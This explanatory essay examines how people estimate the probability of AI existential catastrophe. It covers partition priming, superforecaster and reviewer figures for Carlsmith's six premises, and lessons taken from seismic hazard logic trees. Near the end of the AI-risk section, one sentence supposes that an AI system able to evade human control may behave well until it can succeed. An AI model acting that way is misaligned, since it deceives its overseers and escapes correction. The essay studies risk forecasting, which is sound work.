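People's estimates also depend on how many answers a question seems to have. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) compared two questions about the same event. One asked for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, and the other for the probability that the hottest day next week would be Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities, Sunday or not Sunday, and draws people toward one half, while the second suggests seven days and draws them toward one seventh.

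Craig Fox and Robert Clemen reported in 2005 that people's estimates lean toward equal shares for whichever branches the question lists. This tendency was weaker in people who knew the subject better, but experts in decision analysis also showed it.

In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 American participants. Most of the scenarios showed the effect again, but one question in the first study and all of the last study did not consistently support it. Espinosa (2025) assessed the replication for a scientific review service in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, and reported that seven of the eleven estimated effects were in the original direction but smaller, and two could not be distinguished from zero. The bias seems to be real but weaker than the original studies suggested.

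Carlsmith's conclusion can be put to people in at least three ways:

- Asked directly whether all six premises will be true, they have two possible answers, which suggests 50%.
- Asked which premise will be the first to fail, if any does, they have seven possible answers, which suggests about 14%.
- Asked about each premise in turn, they answer six yes-or-no questions. A weight of 50% on each gives a total of 1.6%.

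It would be easy to conclude that the staged version is the one that goes wrong. That depends on what the right answer is. Suppose that a forecaster would, on full reflection, give every stage the same weight, but that any yes-or-no question pulls her answer a fifth of the way toward 50%. (The size of the pull is invented.)

| Weight on reflection for each of six stages | Correct total | Total from six questions | Total from one direct question |
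|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 30% | 53% |
| 60% | 4.7% | 3.8% | 14% |
| 30% | 0.07% | 0.15% | 10% |

If catastrophe is as likely as Soares believes, the staged method does much worse, because people avoid extreme numbers, as Yudkowsky argues. But six equal weights of about 61% would give Carlsmith's total, and at that level the same bias lowers the product only slightly, to 3.8%, while almost tripling the direct estimate, to 14%. Nearly all of the gap in this case comes from the direct question, though someone who already suspects that the risk is high will see it as proof of the multiple-stage fallacy.

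### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

There is also some evidence about AI risk itself. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, to estimate the probabilities of the premises in Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, first worked alone in September 2022. They then discussed the questions as a team, other superforecasters joined in, and everyone could revise their numbers until May 2023.

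| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median working alone, 2022 | Median after discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems are feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. A trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
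| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Total they stated | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

When the forecasters worked alone, their stated total was only a third of the product of their stage probabilities. After discussion, it was about five times the product, as a critic of staged arguments would predict. Because these gaps are in opposite directions, the two rounds can't both be evidence of the same bias.

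Neither gap has to involve a mistake by anyone, because the product of the medians is generally not the median of the products. Suppose three forecasters estimate two stages. One gives the stages 20% and 90%, another gives 90% and 20%, and the third gives 20% and 20%. Their products are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median total is 18%. But the median for each stage is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. The group shows a gap nearly as large as the one in May 2023, even though each forecaster is consistent.

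The individual forecasts from the first round are more useful. Of the 21 forecasters, three did not give a single number for the total, and Carlsmith had averaged one person's two sets of answers. For 13 of the other 17, the stated total matches the product of that person's six weights, apart from small differences that rounding could explain. Most of these 13 presumably calculated their totals by multiplying, so their totals are not evidence of what they would have answered if asked only about the conclusion.

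That leaves four people whose totals differ clearly from their products:

| Forecaster | Product of own weights | Stated total |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

Three of the four people stated a total above the product of their weights, but the two very large gaps look more like misunderstandings than a subtle bias. In both cases, the stated total equals the person's weight for stage 5. AI expert 4's total also can't be the probability that all six premises are true, because the first four weights multiply to only 2.4%. As with the Unlikelihood Effect, a few unusual answers could easily make a pattern appear in a small group.

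The final section of Good Judgment's survey addressed the multiple-stage fallacy by asking each forecaster whether the product of their six premise probabilities differed significantly from a direct estimate of the same conclusion, and in which direction. This was a good question, but the forecasters answered it after thinking about the six premises for a long time. Carlsmith had the same difficulty when he tried to assess a shorter version of his own argument.

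The superforecasters' answers to a separate set of questions show how much wording and scope could matter. They gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. These multiply to 2.4%, over ten times the product of their probabilities for Carlsmith's premises. The later deadline could justify much of the difference, because it allows another 130 years for a catastrophe to happen. But the forecasters also thought Carlsmith's kind of system was twice as likely as AGI to exist by 2070, and he wondered whether the two definitions differ enough to justify that.

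The stages do show that the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree mainly about what would follow a trillion dollars of damage. The superforecasters' first four weights multiply to about 10%, not far below Carlsmith's 13.5%. Replacing their weights for stages 5 and 6 with his raises their product from 0.2% to 4%. Carlsmith was reluctant to defer to them on stage 6, which he considers largely a matter of ethics, but with his 95% there and their 5% for stage 5, the product is still only 0.5%. A direct forecast of 1% would not have shown that so much depends on whether people can recover from a disaster.

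### The invited reviewers

Open Philanthropy also collected reviews of Carlsmith's draft from twelve people, including philosophers and AI researchers. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest total, 0.00002%, and Soares gave the highest, more than 77%, which is almost four million times as large. The median was about 3%.

Thorstad's total is tiny mainly because of two weights, 0.1% for stage 3 and 0.5% for stage 5. If both were 40%, as in Carlsmith's estimate, and Thorstad's other weights stayed the same, the product would be about 0.7%, some 32,000 times higher. Splitting the question differently would probably not remove this disagreement, because it is about two particular claims.

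Nine reviewers gave a number for all six premises. Eight of them gave a total within one percentage point of the product of their six numbers, so they too seem to have multiplied. The exception is Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher known for his forecasts, who raised the multiple-stage fallacy in his review. His numbers multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk by 2070 at 65%.

Kokotajlo's two figures can both be right if the 65% includes catastrophes that happen even when one of the six premises fails. By his weights, at least one premise fails in about 56% of futures. To reach 65%, he would need to think that roughly 38% of those futures still end in catastrophe. If that seems too high to him, he should raise some of the weights or lower the total.

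### Which estimate should give way?

Suppose a forecaster's weights multiply to 5%, but her direct estimate is 15%. The product may be too low because she didn't raise the later weights enough, or because the yes-or-no questions pulled high weights down. Or the direct estimate may be too high because she forgot how many things have to be true, as Bar-Hillel's participants did, or because the direct question pulled a low probability up. All of these mistakes produce a gap in the same direction, so she can't tell from the gap which one she made.

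The superforecasters' and reviewers' estimates can't show whether splitting the question changes people's totals, because nearly everyone saw the premises before giving a total. A better experiment would randomly assign forecasters to two groups. One group would see only the conclusion, defined carefully enough to include everything in the six premises, and estimate its probability directly. The other would see only the premises and estimate a probability for each. The experimenters would then multiply each person's premise probabilities and compare the products with the direct estimates. Multiplying the group's median probabilities instead could create a gap even if the format had no effect. The experiment would measure how much the format matters, but it would not show which group was closer to the truth, because the event may not happen until 2070.

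A forecaster with two conflicting totals can look for the stages that account for the difference. AI expert 9's first four weights multiply to about 27%, so a total of 15% implies a 55% chance that a trillion dollars of damage would lead to an existential catastrophe. The expert's weights for stages 5 and 6 imply a 1.5% chance. Choosing between 55% and 1.5%, with reasons, should be easier than deciding in the abstract whether to trust multiplication.

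## How do earthquake analysts use logic trees, and are their weights probabilities?

Engineers who design a dam or a nuclear power station need to know how strongly the ground might shake at the site. Seismologists estimate this with a probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA), which combines models fitted to data with weights chosen by experts. They have argued in print since 2005 about what those weights mean, and a regulator reads their analyses, so they have had to be more careful than most people who attach numbers to AI risk.

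### What a hazard analysis computes

The result is the chance that shaking at a site will exceed a given level within a given time. Analysts often express it as a 10% chance in 50 years (Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini, 2023, *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)*). That corresponds to once in 475 years on average, or about 0.21% a year.

The calculation uses an earthquake model, which gives the location, size and frequency of possible earthquakes, and a ground-motion model, which gives the likely shaking at the site for an earthquake of a given size and distance. Suppose a fault near a town produces an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more once every 20 years on average. Nine in ten of these earthquakes are moderate, with a 2% chance of shaking the town harder than its bridge can withstand, and one in ten is large, with a 30% chance. The average chance per earthquake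 is therefore (0.9 × 0.02) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.048. With 0.05 earthquakes a year, shaking exceeds the bridge's limit 0.05 × 0.048 = 0.0024 times a year, or about once in 417 years. The analyst adds the figures for any other faults nearby, then repeats the calculation for other levels of shaking.

All of this describes chance variation, the aleatory kind of uncertainty. But nobody knows the inputs exactly. Records of past earthquakes often cover only a few centuries, and Zanetti and colleagues note that a full test of a hazard model would take thousands of years of data. Many analysts assume that the yearly number N of earthquakes of magnitude m or more follows the Gutenberg–Richter formula,

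log₁₀ N = a − bm,

where a and b are constants for the region. If the fault has 0.05 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more a year, then b = 0.9 implies one of magnitude 7 or more about every 1,260 years, and b = 1.1 implies one about every 3,170 years. In both cases, a 300-year record would most likely contain no such earthquake, so the record can't do much to settle which value is right. Ground-motion models differ as well, especially where few instruments have recorded strong shaking.

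### From weights to a hazard figure

A logic tree lets the analyst use several models. Suppose she gives earthquake model A a weight of 0.6 and model B a weight of 0.4, and gives ground-motion models X and Y weights of 0.7 and 0.3. For each combination of an earthquake model and a ground-motion model, she calculates the yearly chance that shaking will exceed the bridge's limit.

| Path | Weight of the path | Yearly chance from those models | Weight × chance |
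|---|---|---|---|
| A, then X | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.10% | 0.042% |
| A, then Y | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.20% | 0.036% |
| B, then X | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.20% | 0.056% |
| B, then Y | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.50% | 0.060% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.194% |

If E is the event that shaking exceeds the limit, and B₁ to Bₙ are the paths, the total is

P(E) = P(B₁) × P(E | B₁) + … + P(Bₙ) × P(E | Bₙ).

The path with the smallest weight contributes the largest share of the total, almost a third. Changing a weight shows how much the total depends on it. For example, raising Y's weight from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the total to 0.23%. The University of South Florida's *Forecasting lava flows with a logic tree*, which applies the method to volcanoes, recommends doing this to find where more research would be worthwhile.

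The analyst multiplies the weights along each path, as Carlsmith does along his chain, but then she adds up the paths. Her total is a weighted average of the four figures in the table, so it must lie between 0.10% and 0.50%. Even if she added twenty more forks with moderate weights, the total would still lie between the lowest and highest figures at the ends of the tree. In a staged argument, every stage has a "no" branch that ends without a catastrophe, so each extra stage with a weight below 100% lowers the total. The multiple-stage fallacy therefore has no direct counterpart in a logic tree, where avoiding extreme weights pulls the total toward the plain average of the models rather than toward zero.

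The models must also predict the same quantity before an analyst can average them. *On the use of logic trees for ground-motion prediction equations* points out that combining ground-motion models generally takes several conversions, because researchers measure shaking and distance from the fault in different ways. The choice of conversion can noticeably change the result.

### The experts who supply the weights

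According to *Logic-trees*, part of the manual for the seismic hazard program OpenQuake, Kulkarni and colleagues (1984) first proposed using logic trees for seismic hazard. Later that decade, two large projects asked experts about earthquakes in the central and eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory covered 69 nuclear power sites for the federal regulator, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) covered most of the same sites. Both published their results in 1989, and for most sites their averages differed significantly.

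Several later studies did not fully explain the gap. Many specialists suspected that it came more from how the projects used their experts than from geology. Livermore questioned its experts individually, while EPRI put its geologists and seismologists into teams. Livermore also asked experts about ground motion, whereas EPRI's own analysts chose and weighted the ground-motion models.

In 1993 the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Some of these organizations wanted it to resolve the dispute between the two studies, but its seven members decided instead to recommend a better procedure, which they published in *Recommendations for PSHA* (1997).

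The committee thought that confusion about experts' roles had caused much of the trouble. A proponent argues for a particular model, often his own. An evaluator judges all the models, and an integrator turns the judgements into one set of weights. The same scientist can be a proponent at one meeting and an evaluator at the next, but he must know which role he is playing. The experts only had to accept the final weights as a fair picture of the views in their group, or among informed specialists generally. The committee didn't expect them all to believe the same model, or even to agree on the weights.

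SSHAC described four levels of study, from one or a few analysts reviewing the literature to a panel of experts with a facilitator. A US National Academies panel reviewed the work and thought its most important message was that choosing experts wisely and facilitating skilfully can improve a study. SSHAC had concentrated on Level 4, the most elaborate, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published guidance on Levels 3 and 4 in 2012 and on all four in 2018. At Level 3, a team of experts does the evaluating and integrating together. At Level 4, individual experts or several teams do it separately, and a facilitator combines their results. The NRC considers Levels 3 and 4 equally reassuring for a regulator. Cost and effort increase most between Levels 2 and 3.

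A Level 3 or 4 study includes at least three workshops. At the first, participants identify the questions that most affect the hazard estimate and the data relevant to them. At the second, proponents defend their models under questioning. At the third, the evaluators present a preliminary tree and a separate review panel challenges it. The reviewers follow the project throughout and must state in writing at the end whether the team considered the relevant data and justified its choices.

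Parts of this guidance address problems that also appear in AI forecasts. The NRC lists "ignoring conditioning events", meaning unstated assumptions behind an estimate, among the common biases, and tells the leaders to ask experts for every assumption they made. To keep experts from adjusting their weights to reach a hazard figure they already expect, it advises teams to show early results only as ratios to a reference case. Experts can then see which choices matter without seeing the actual level of hazard. The NRC also says that a model considered indefensible should get no branch, rather than a low weight just to appear inclusive.

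An integrator can still combine the weights incorrectly. Suppose one expert gives model A a weight of 0.8 and X, given A, a weight of 0.8, while another expert gives 0.2 for both. Averaging at each fork gives 0.5 and 0.5, so the path through A and X gets 0.25. But the experts' weights for that path are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. To average the experts' opinions, the integrator has to combine whole trees rather than single forks. Multiplying the superforecasters' median weights for Carlsmith's premises creates a similar problem.

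### What a weight is a probability of

The formula for the total is a theorem of probability only if the paths are mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive. Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, questioned whether real trees can meet these conditions.

Different values of a single parameter exclude each other, since b can't be both 0.9 and 1.1, but two sets of equations can look different and still express much the same idea. Suppose a tree contains two models with equal weights, one giving a yearly chance of 0.1% and the other 0.4%. The average is 0.25%. If a colleague adds a near copy of the first model and gives all three a weight of one third, the average falls to about 0.2%, even though there is no new evidence about earthquakes. The two similar models should have shared the first model's original weight of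 0.5.

Leaving out similar models reduces this problem but makes the tree more likely to omit something. Zanetti and colleagues distinguish two standards for completeness. The strict one requires a tree to include every possible value, which is feasible for a parameter with a known range. The weaker one requires it to include every plausible model in the scientific literature. A tree can meet the weaker standard even when the truth lies outside all its branches, and then the total is not guaranteed to be the right credence.

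Scherbaum and Kuehn (2011), in *Logic Tree Branch Weights and Probabilities*, argued that analysts must treat weights as probabilities from the start. They criticized a common shortcut in which the analyst grades each model for quality and divides each grade by the sum of the grades. The resulting weights add up to 1, but they aren't necessarily degrees of belief.

Suppose an analyst gives each of ten models a grade between 5 and 8 out of 10. A model's weight is lowest, at 5/77 or about 0.065, if it gets a 5 and the other nine get 8s. It is highest, at 8/53 or about 0.15, if it gets an 8 and the others get 5s. The weights stay in this range however strongly the analyst prefers one model to another. With a hundred models graded the same way, no weight could exceed 0.016.

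Grading the models this way can make the hazard figure seem less sensitive to opinions about them than it is. Suppose five of the ten models give a yearly chance of 0.1% and the other five give 0.3%. If the first five get 8s and the others get 5s, the weighted average is 0.177%. Reversing the grades changes it only to 0.223%, because the higher-graded group gets only about 62% of the weight in either case. An analyst who was 90% confident in the first group would get 0.12%, and one who was 90% confident in the second would get 0.28%.

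The grades may well be sensible as grades, but the analyst wasn't asked how probable the models were, so it is a mistake to assume that a model graded 8 is 1.6 times as probable as one graded 5.

Runge and Scherbaum (2012), in *The Quantification of Consistent Subjective Logic Tree Branch Weights for PSHA*, add that people who weight many branches at once tend to start from equal shares and adjust too little, the same bias that Fox and Clemen found. They built a computer tool that shows an expert only a few models at a time and asks for relative weights. If she finds A three times as believable as B, and B twice as believable as C, then A should be six times as believable as C. If she says four times when asked to compare A and C directly, her answers conflict. The tool calculates the weights that best fit all her answers and uses the amount of conflict to indicate how reliable those weights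 are.

If a weight is a credence, it must be a credence in some claim. SSHAC's report treats a weight as confidence that a model is correct. But every earthquake model simplifies, so a strict analyst would give each one a probability of zero, and the weights could not add up to 1. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, agrees that models are never true and reads a weight as the probability that a model is the best of those considered. Ignoring ties, exactly one model in the set is the best, so the branches are exclusive and exhaustive on this reading.

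On his reading the weights are probabilities, but the tree's total may not be. To get a probability, an analyst has to multiply each weight by the chance of strong shaking given that the model is the best of the set, and that chance may differ from the model's own figure. Suppose three models put the yearly chance of strong shaking at 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. An analyst has credences of 30%, 40% and 10% that these figures are correct, and a credence of 20% that the real figure is 0.6%. If it is 0.6%, the 0.3% model is still the closest, so her credence that this model is the best is 30%. With weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the tree gives a yearly chance of 0.20%, but her credences imply 0.26%.

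This matters most when all the available models err in the same direction. The NRC warns that published models may not cover a wide enough range. The practical remedy is to build new ones, which the NRC allows teams to do. Which model is best also depends on what is being estimated. Zanetti and colleagues cite work by Grandori and colleagues (1998) in which one model could be more reliable for shaking expected every 50 years and another for shaking expected every 475 years. An analyst who has to give each model a single weight should therefore know which figure she is estimating.

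The final weights represent a community of experts, so the integrator may arrive at a combined model that no individual expert would choose. The pooled weights can then satisfy every axiom of probability without being anyone's degrees of belief, unless somebody adopts them. With so many contributors, it can also be unclear who is responsible for the result, which Zanetti and colleagues call the "no one's model" problem. SSHAC makes the integrator responsible, so critics have someone to question. If experts find fixed numerical weights artificial, its report allows the integrator to take account of their views without assigning exact numbers. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva go further in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* and treat the branches as a sample of reasonable models instead of a complete list.

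A branch weight can arguably be a probability if someone states a precise claim and chooses the weight as their credence in it. Many weights used in practice don't meet these conditions. According to OpenQuake's manual, users may regard a weight as either a degree of confidence or a probability, and the program runs the same way in both cases. When a tree has too many paths to calculate, the program selects paths at random, each with a chance equal to its weight. This treats the weights as probabilities, even if the analyst who entered them only meant to grade the models.

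### How a tree handles dependence

*Confidence in probabilistic risk assessment* describes a logic tree as a sequence of modelling choices, where each weight is conditional on all the earlier choices being correct, as in the chain rule. If ground-motion model X suits the small faults in earthquake model A but not the large ones in model B, the analyst can give X a weight of 0.7 after A and 0.4 after B. She puts the more basic choice first because that makes the later weights easier to judge.

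Some choices arise only on certain paths through the tree. If a line of hills is an active fault in one model but not in another, only the first model needs branches for the fault's angle. OpenQuake lets users attach a set of branches to particular earlier branches, particular faults or a type of region. For example, a user can apply one set of ground-motion models to earthquakes in geologically active areas and another to those in the stable interior of a continent.

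Analysts can also tie branches together, so that a single choice applies to many faults. UCERF3, a forecast of California's earthquakes by Field and colleagues (2014), does this on a large scale. The US Geological Survey used it for California in its national hazard models of 2014 and 2018, and extended its approach across the western United States in the 2023 model. The tree offers these choices:

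- two maps of the known faults
- four models of how fast the faults slip
- five formulas relating the size of a rupture to its magnitude
- two patterns for how slip varies along a rupture
- three values for the statewide rate of earthquakes
- three maximum magnitudes for earthquakes away from known faults
- two maps of where those earthquakes occur

Multiplying the numbers of options gives 2 × 4 × 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 1,440 paths. Each path uses a single slip model to set the rates for every fault in the state, so the tree represents how a mistake in one model's method can lead it to overestimate slip on many faults at once. But no path uses one slip model for southern California and another for the north, so the tree may overstate how strongly the errors on different faults are correlated.

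Tying branches has a different effect here than in a staged argument. Suppose each of two faults contributes a yearly chance of either 0.1% or 0.3%, with equal weights. If the branches are tied, the sum is 0.2% or 0.6%. If the choices are separate, it can also be 0.4%. Because the analyst adds the two contributions, the average is 0.4% either way, and tying only spreads the results out.

The probabilities of the stages are multiplied together, so tying the stages changes the average too. In the earlier example where alignment is either hard or easy, holding that fact fixed across the stages more than doubled the total. A forecaster who forgets to tie Carlsmith's stages therefore gets the wrong total, whereas an earthquake analyst who forgets to tie her branches may still get the right average.

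### Has anyone checked the results?

Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017), in *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?*, object that governments and industry have relied on the method for decades although nobody has validated it by objective testing. They point to destructive earthquakes in regions that hazard maps had rated as relatively safe, including the 2011 earthquake off Tohoku, Japan. They and other critics also object that expert opinions stand in for missing data. Some of the method's supporters accept that description, including Hanks and Cornell, who wrote in 1994 that diverse expert opinion would become "surrogate data".

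A single disaster in a low-rated region doesn't refute a map. A map with many low-rated regions implies that strong shaking will hit a few of them, so a critic has to show that it happens too often. Showing this at any one site takes a long time. Suppose two models have equal weights, and strong shaking at a site occurs every 475 years on average under the first and every 950 years under the second. By Bayes' rule, an analyst should multiply each weight by the probability of what happened under that model, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. The probability of 50 years without strong shaking is 90% under the first model and 95% under the second, so after 50 quiet years the first model's weight falls only from 50% to 49%. Exactly one instance of strong shaking in that time would instead raise it to 65%, which is still far from decisive.

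Analysts can speed this up by testing many sites together. Across 100 such sites, the two models predict about 10.5 and 5.3 instances in 50 years, a difference that is easier to detect. But one large earthquake can shake dozens of sites, so they don't count as 100 separate tests. Analysts can also test forecasts of small earthquakes, which happen often enough to provide data. Zanetti and colleagues describe a Californian experiment of this kind, and Marzocchi and Zechar (2011) consider such testing more objective than combining expert opinions. But it helps with large earthquakes only if models that predict small ones well also predict large ones well, which is hard to establish because large ones are so rare.

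Natural features occasionally provide a longer record of shaking. The seismologist James Brune studied precariously balanced rocks in southern California that strong shaking would have toppled. Some have stood for thousands of years, which limits how hard the ground there can have shaken in that time and suggests that the hazard shown on some maps was too high for parts of the Mojave Desert.

Grandori and colleagues tried to compare models without waiting for more earthquakes. They assumed that a particular model was true, used it to generate 1,000 artificial earthquake records, each as short as the real one, and counted how often a competing model came close to the right answer when fitted to them. A model that does well even when another one is true is a safer choice. But the method only tests how a model performs when the true model is one that somebody has thought of.

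The NRC gives a more modest answer. It acknowledges that there is no quantitative test to prove that a study has captured the full range of defensible views, and that such a test would make its procedure unnecessary. It relies on documentation and on reviewers who confirm that the team followed the procedure. This is a reasonable way for a regulator to make a decision that it can't postpone for a thousand years. It can also make studies of the same site less likely to disagree, as the Livermore and EPRI studies originally did. But two studies can follow the same procedure and agree on a wrong number, so Mulargia and colleagues' main complaint still applies to the strong, rare shaking that matters most to a nuclear power station.

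### Using these methods for AI risk

The tied branch is the most useful part of a logic tree for AI risk forecasters to borrow. Carlsmith's proposal to make a common cause a separate premise is close to it. A tree also has a branch for easy alignment, so the forecaster doesn't have to remember to add the futures where alignment is easy and the stages come true anyway. The fork between hard and easy alignment belongs to a logic tree, and the stages after it form an event tree, so she still multiplies probabilities along each path to catastrophe. Averaging over the first fork keeps her from forgetting the common cause, but she could still set the stage weights too low.

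Forecasters could also copy the NRC's precaution about early results. Most of the superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises gave totals that matched the product of their individual estimates, so they probably knew their totals when they settled on their final weights. An organiser could hide the total and report only that moving stage 5 from 5% to 40% would multiply it by eight. Forecasters would then see which stages deserve more thought, but would be less tempted to adjust their weights until the total looked right.

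SSHAC's roles are harder to apply to AI risk. Carlsmith and Soares acted as proponents in their published exchange, and other people could act as evaluators. But the integrator tries to represent an informed technical community, and people don't agree on who belongs to that community for AI risk. The highest total from Carlsmith's reviewers was almost four million times the lowest. An integrator who followed the NRC's rule against token weights would have to decide whether either of these views was indefensible, which is much of what the reviewers disagree about.

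AI forecasters also lack anything like the models at the ends of an earthquake tree. Once the analyst has chosen models B and Y, she can calculate a yearly chance from recorded earthquakes and measured shaking. A forecaster who has chosen "alignment is hard" has no such calculation and must make another judgement for each stage.

Forecasters could in principle be tested on small events, since AI systems already cause minor incidents and people can forecast how often they will happen. A forecaster with a good record on those would deserve some extra trust at stage 4, and perhaps less at stage 5. Seismologists are unsure whether large earthquakes follow the same pattern as small ones. With AI there is a more specific reason for doubt, because a system that can evade human control may behave well until it has a chance to succeed.

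## Should the result be one number or a range?

Seismologists who agree on every branch and weight of a logic tree can still disagree about what to report. In the earlier bridge example, the yearly chance of strong shaking was 0.10% on paths with 42% of the weight, 0.20% on paths with 46%, and 0.50% on the remaining 12%. The analyst could report the weighted mean, which is 0.194%. She could also report percentiles, which she finds by listing the results from lowest to highest and adding up their weights until they reach a given percentage of the total. The 5th percentile is 0.10%, the 50th (the median) is 0.20%, and the 95th is 0.50%.

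McGuire, Cornell and Toro (2005) argued for the mean, and so did Musson (2005), in *Against fractiles* ("fractile" is another word for percentile). They hold that the mean is the hazard itself. Abrahamson and Bommer described the hazard with percentiles instead, as the UCERF3 team later did for California. Many studies report both the mean and percentiles. Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues, in *Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies*, treat the spread between percentiles as a measure of how much uncertainty a study has captured.

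The choice between the mean and the median matters most when a model with little weight gives a high figure. If the 0.50% in the example were 2%, the mean would nearly double to 0.374%, but the median would stay at 0.20%. Someone who prefers the median may think that one doubtful model has too much influence on the mean. But if the analyst really has a credence of 12% in that model, she should want a stronger bridge, and she would see no reason to build one if she used the median.

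### Five biased coins

Marzocchi and colleagues explain the dispute with an example about coins. Tim has two coins, which land heads with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. Tom has three, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. Each boy is equally likely to make the toss, and he is equally likely to use any of his coins. The probability of heads is

(1/4 × 0.4) + (1/4 × 0.3) + (1/6 × 0.7) + (1/6 × 0.7) + (1/6 × 0.8) = 0.54.

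If somebody picks a new boy and a new coin for every toss, about 54% of the tosses will land heads in the long run. If the same boy always tosses the same coin, but we don't know which one, the long-run frequency will match one of the branches (0.3, 0.4, 0.7 or 0.8) and not the average, as with the levee. Marzocchi and colleagues think a seismic logic tree is like this second case, because the right model of a site doesn't change from year to year. They conclude that analysts should stop treating the mean as the true hazard, meaning the long-run frequency of strong shaking.

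For the next toss, though, 0.54 is the right credence in both cases. Anyone betting on that toss should use the mean, even if, as Marzocchi and colleagues write, the mean is no better than the median or the mode as a single-number description of the spread of results.

The two cases give different probabilities when there are several tosses. The probability of ten heads in a row is 0.2% with a new coin each time, but 2.7% with one unknown coin, because each head makes it more likely that the coin is one of Tom's. An insurer that covers the same town for decades similarly needs the separate branches as well as the mean, or it will underestimate the chance of repeated losses.

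### Treating the branches as a sample

Marzocchi and colleagues treat the branches as a sample of the models that informed experts might propose. The analyst can then use this sample to estimate the distribution it came from, an approach they call ensemble modelling. The centre of the distribution is the best guess at the long-run frequency, and its width shows how uncertain that guess is. A branch's weight does not have to be the probability that its model is right. *Challenges of Building Logic Trees for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* also describes branches and weights as together representing a continuous distribution.

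One of their illustrations covers two Italian cities, Cosenza and Bologna. Combining five earthquake models with three ground-motion models gives 15 results for each city. They replace these results with a smooth curve, a Beta distribution with the same mean and variance. The curve extends beyond the lowest and highest results, as it should, because the true value could lie outside them. If the true value is like a sixteenth draw from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 16 places in the ranking, so the chance that it comes first or last is 2 in 16, or about 13%.

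Fitting a curve takes judgement. UCERF3 supplied 7,200 results for each of two Californian cities. A Beta distribution fits the Los Angeles results well, but the Redding results form two separate clusters. The analyst has to decide whether the gap between the clusters is real or nobody has yet built the models that would fill it. A Beta distribution fitted to Tim's and Tom's coins peaks near 0.57, where there is no coin. Fitting that curve would be a mistake if these are the only five coins, but reasonable if the boys took them from a large bag of untested coins.

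Estimates of AI risk may fall into two clusters, with few in between. Growiec and Prettner cite research that found AI experts polarised into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. A smooth curve through their estimates would put a good deal of probability on a moderate risk that few people in either camp believe in.

Marzocchi and Jordan (2014) wanted the full distribution so that they could test forecasts. The analyst first defines a set of comparable observations, such as whether strong shaking occurs at a site in each of many equal periods, and then compares the observed frequency with the distribution. If the frequency falls outside the range that the distribution allows, something is wrong with the set of models. Marzocchi and Jordan call this an ontological error.

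Testing only the mean can lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose one of the five coins lands heads 72 times in 100 tosses. If its true frequency were 0.54, a result that high would occur less than once in a thousand sets of 100 tosses, so an analyst testing the mean would reject the tree. But the tree contains two coins with a probability of 0.7, and 72 heads is an ordinary result for either of them. A result of 95 heads would be a good reason to reject the tree, because none of the five coins is at all likely to produce that many.

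*Earthquake forecasting from paleoseismic records* checked real ranges in a similar way, using traces of past earthquakes on 93 fault segments. The researchers removed the latest earthquake from each record and used the earlier ones to forecast a range that should contain its date 95% of the time. When they averaged several models, the ranges contained 79 of the 93 dates, or 85%, so they were somewhat too narrow. A simpler model, in which earthquakes occur at a constant average rate, gave ranges that contained 89 of the dates but were about twice as wide.

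*Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* compares the forecasts of 27 single models with 597 earthquakes between 2007 and 2018. About 95% of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes, but only two-thirds were consistent with their locations. Nobody can test a range for the probability of an AI catastrophe this way, because there are no repeated cases to count.

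### What Carlsmith's range describes

Carlsmith tried low and high values for his six premises, which multiply to about 1% and 40%. The values average around 46% per premise in the low set and 86% in the high set. He did not say how likely he thought either set was, so 1% to 40% isn't a range that he was, for instance, 90% sure contained the right answer.

If the low and high values for each stage were equally likely to be right, and the stages were independent, all six low values would be right only 1 time in 64. Carlsmith also tried drawing the weights at random, which narrowed the range a bit, but he warned that this method missed some of the correlations. A common cause, such as how hard alignment is, would make it much more likely that the right values are all low or all high.

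He adds that his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. This range shows how one person's credence varies over time. It is a good reason not to rely heavily on the 5%, but it doesn't describe anything researchers could find out about AI.

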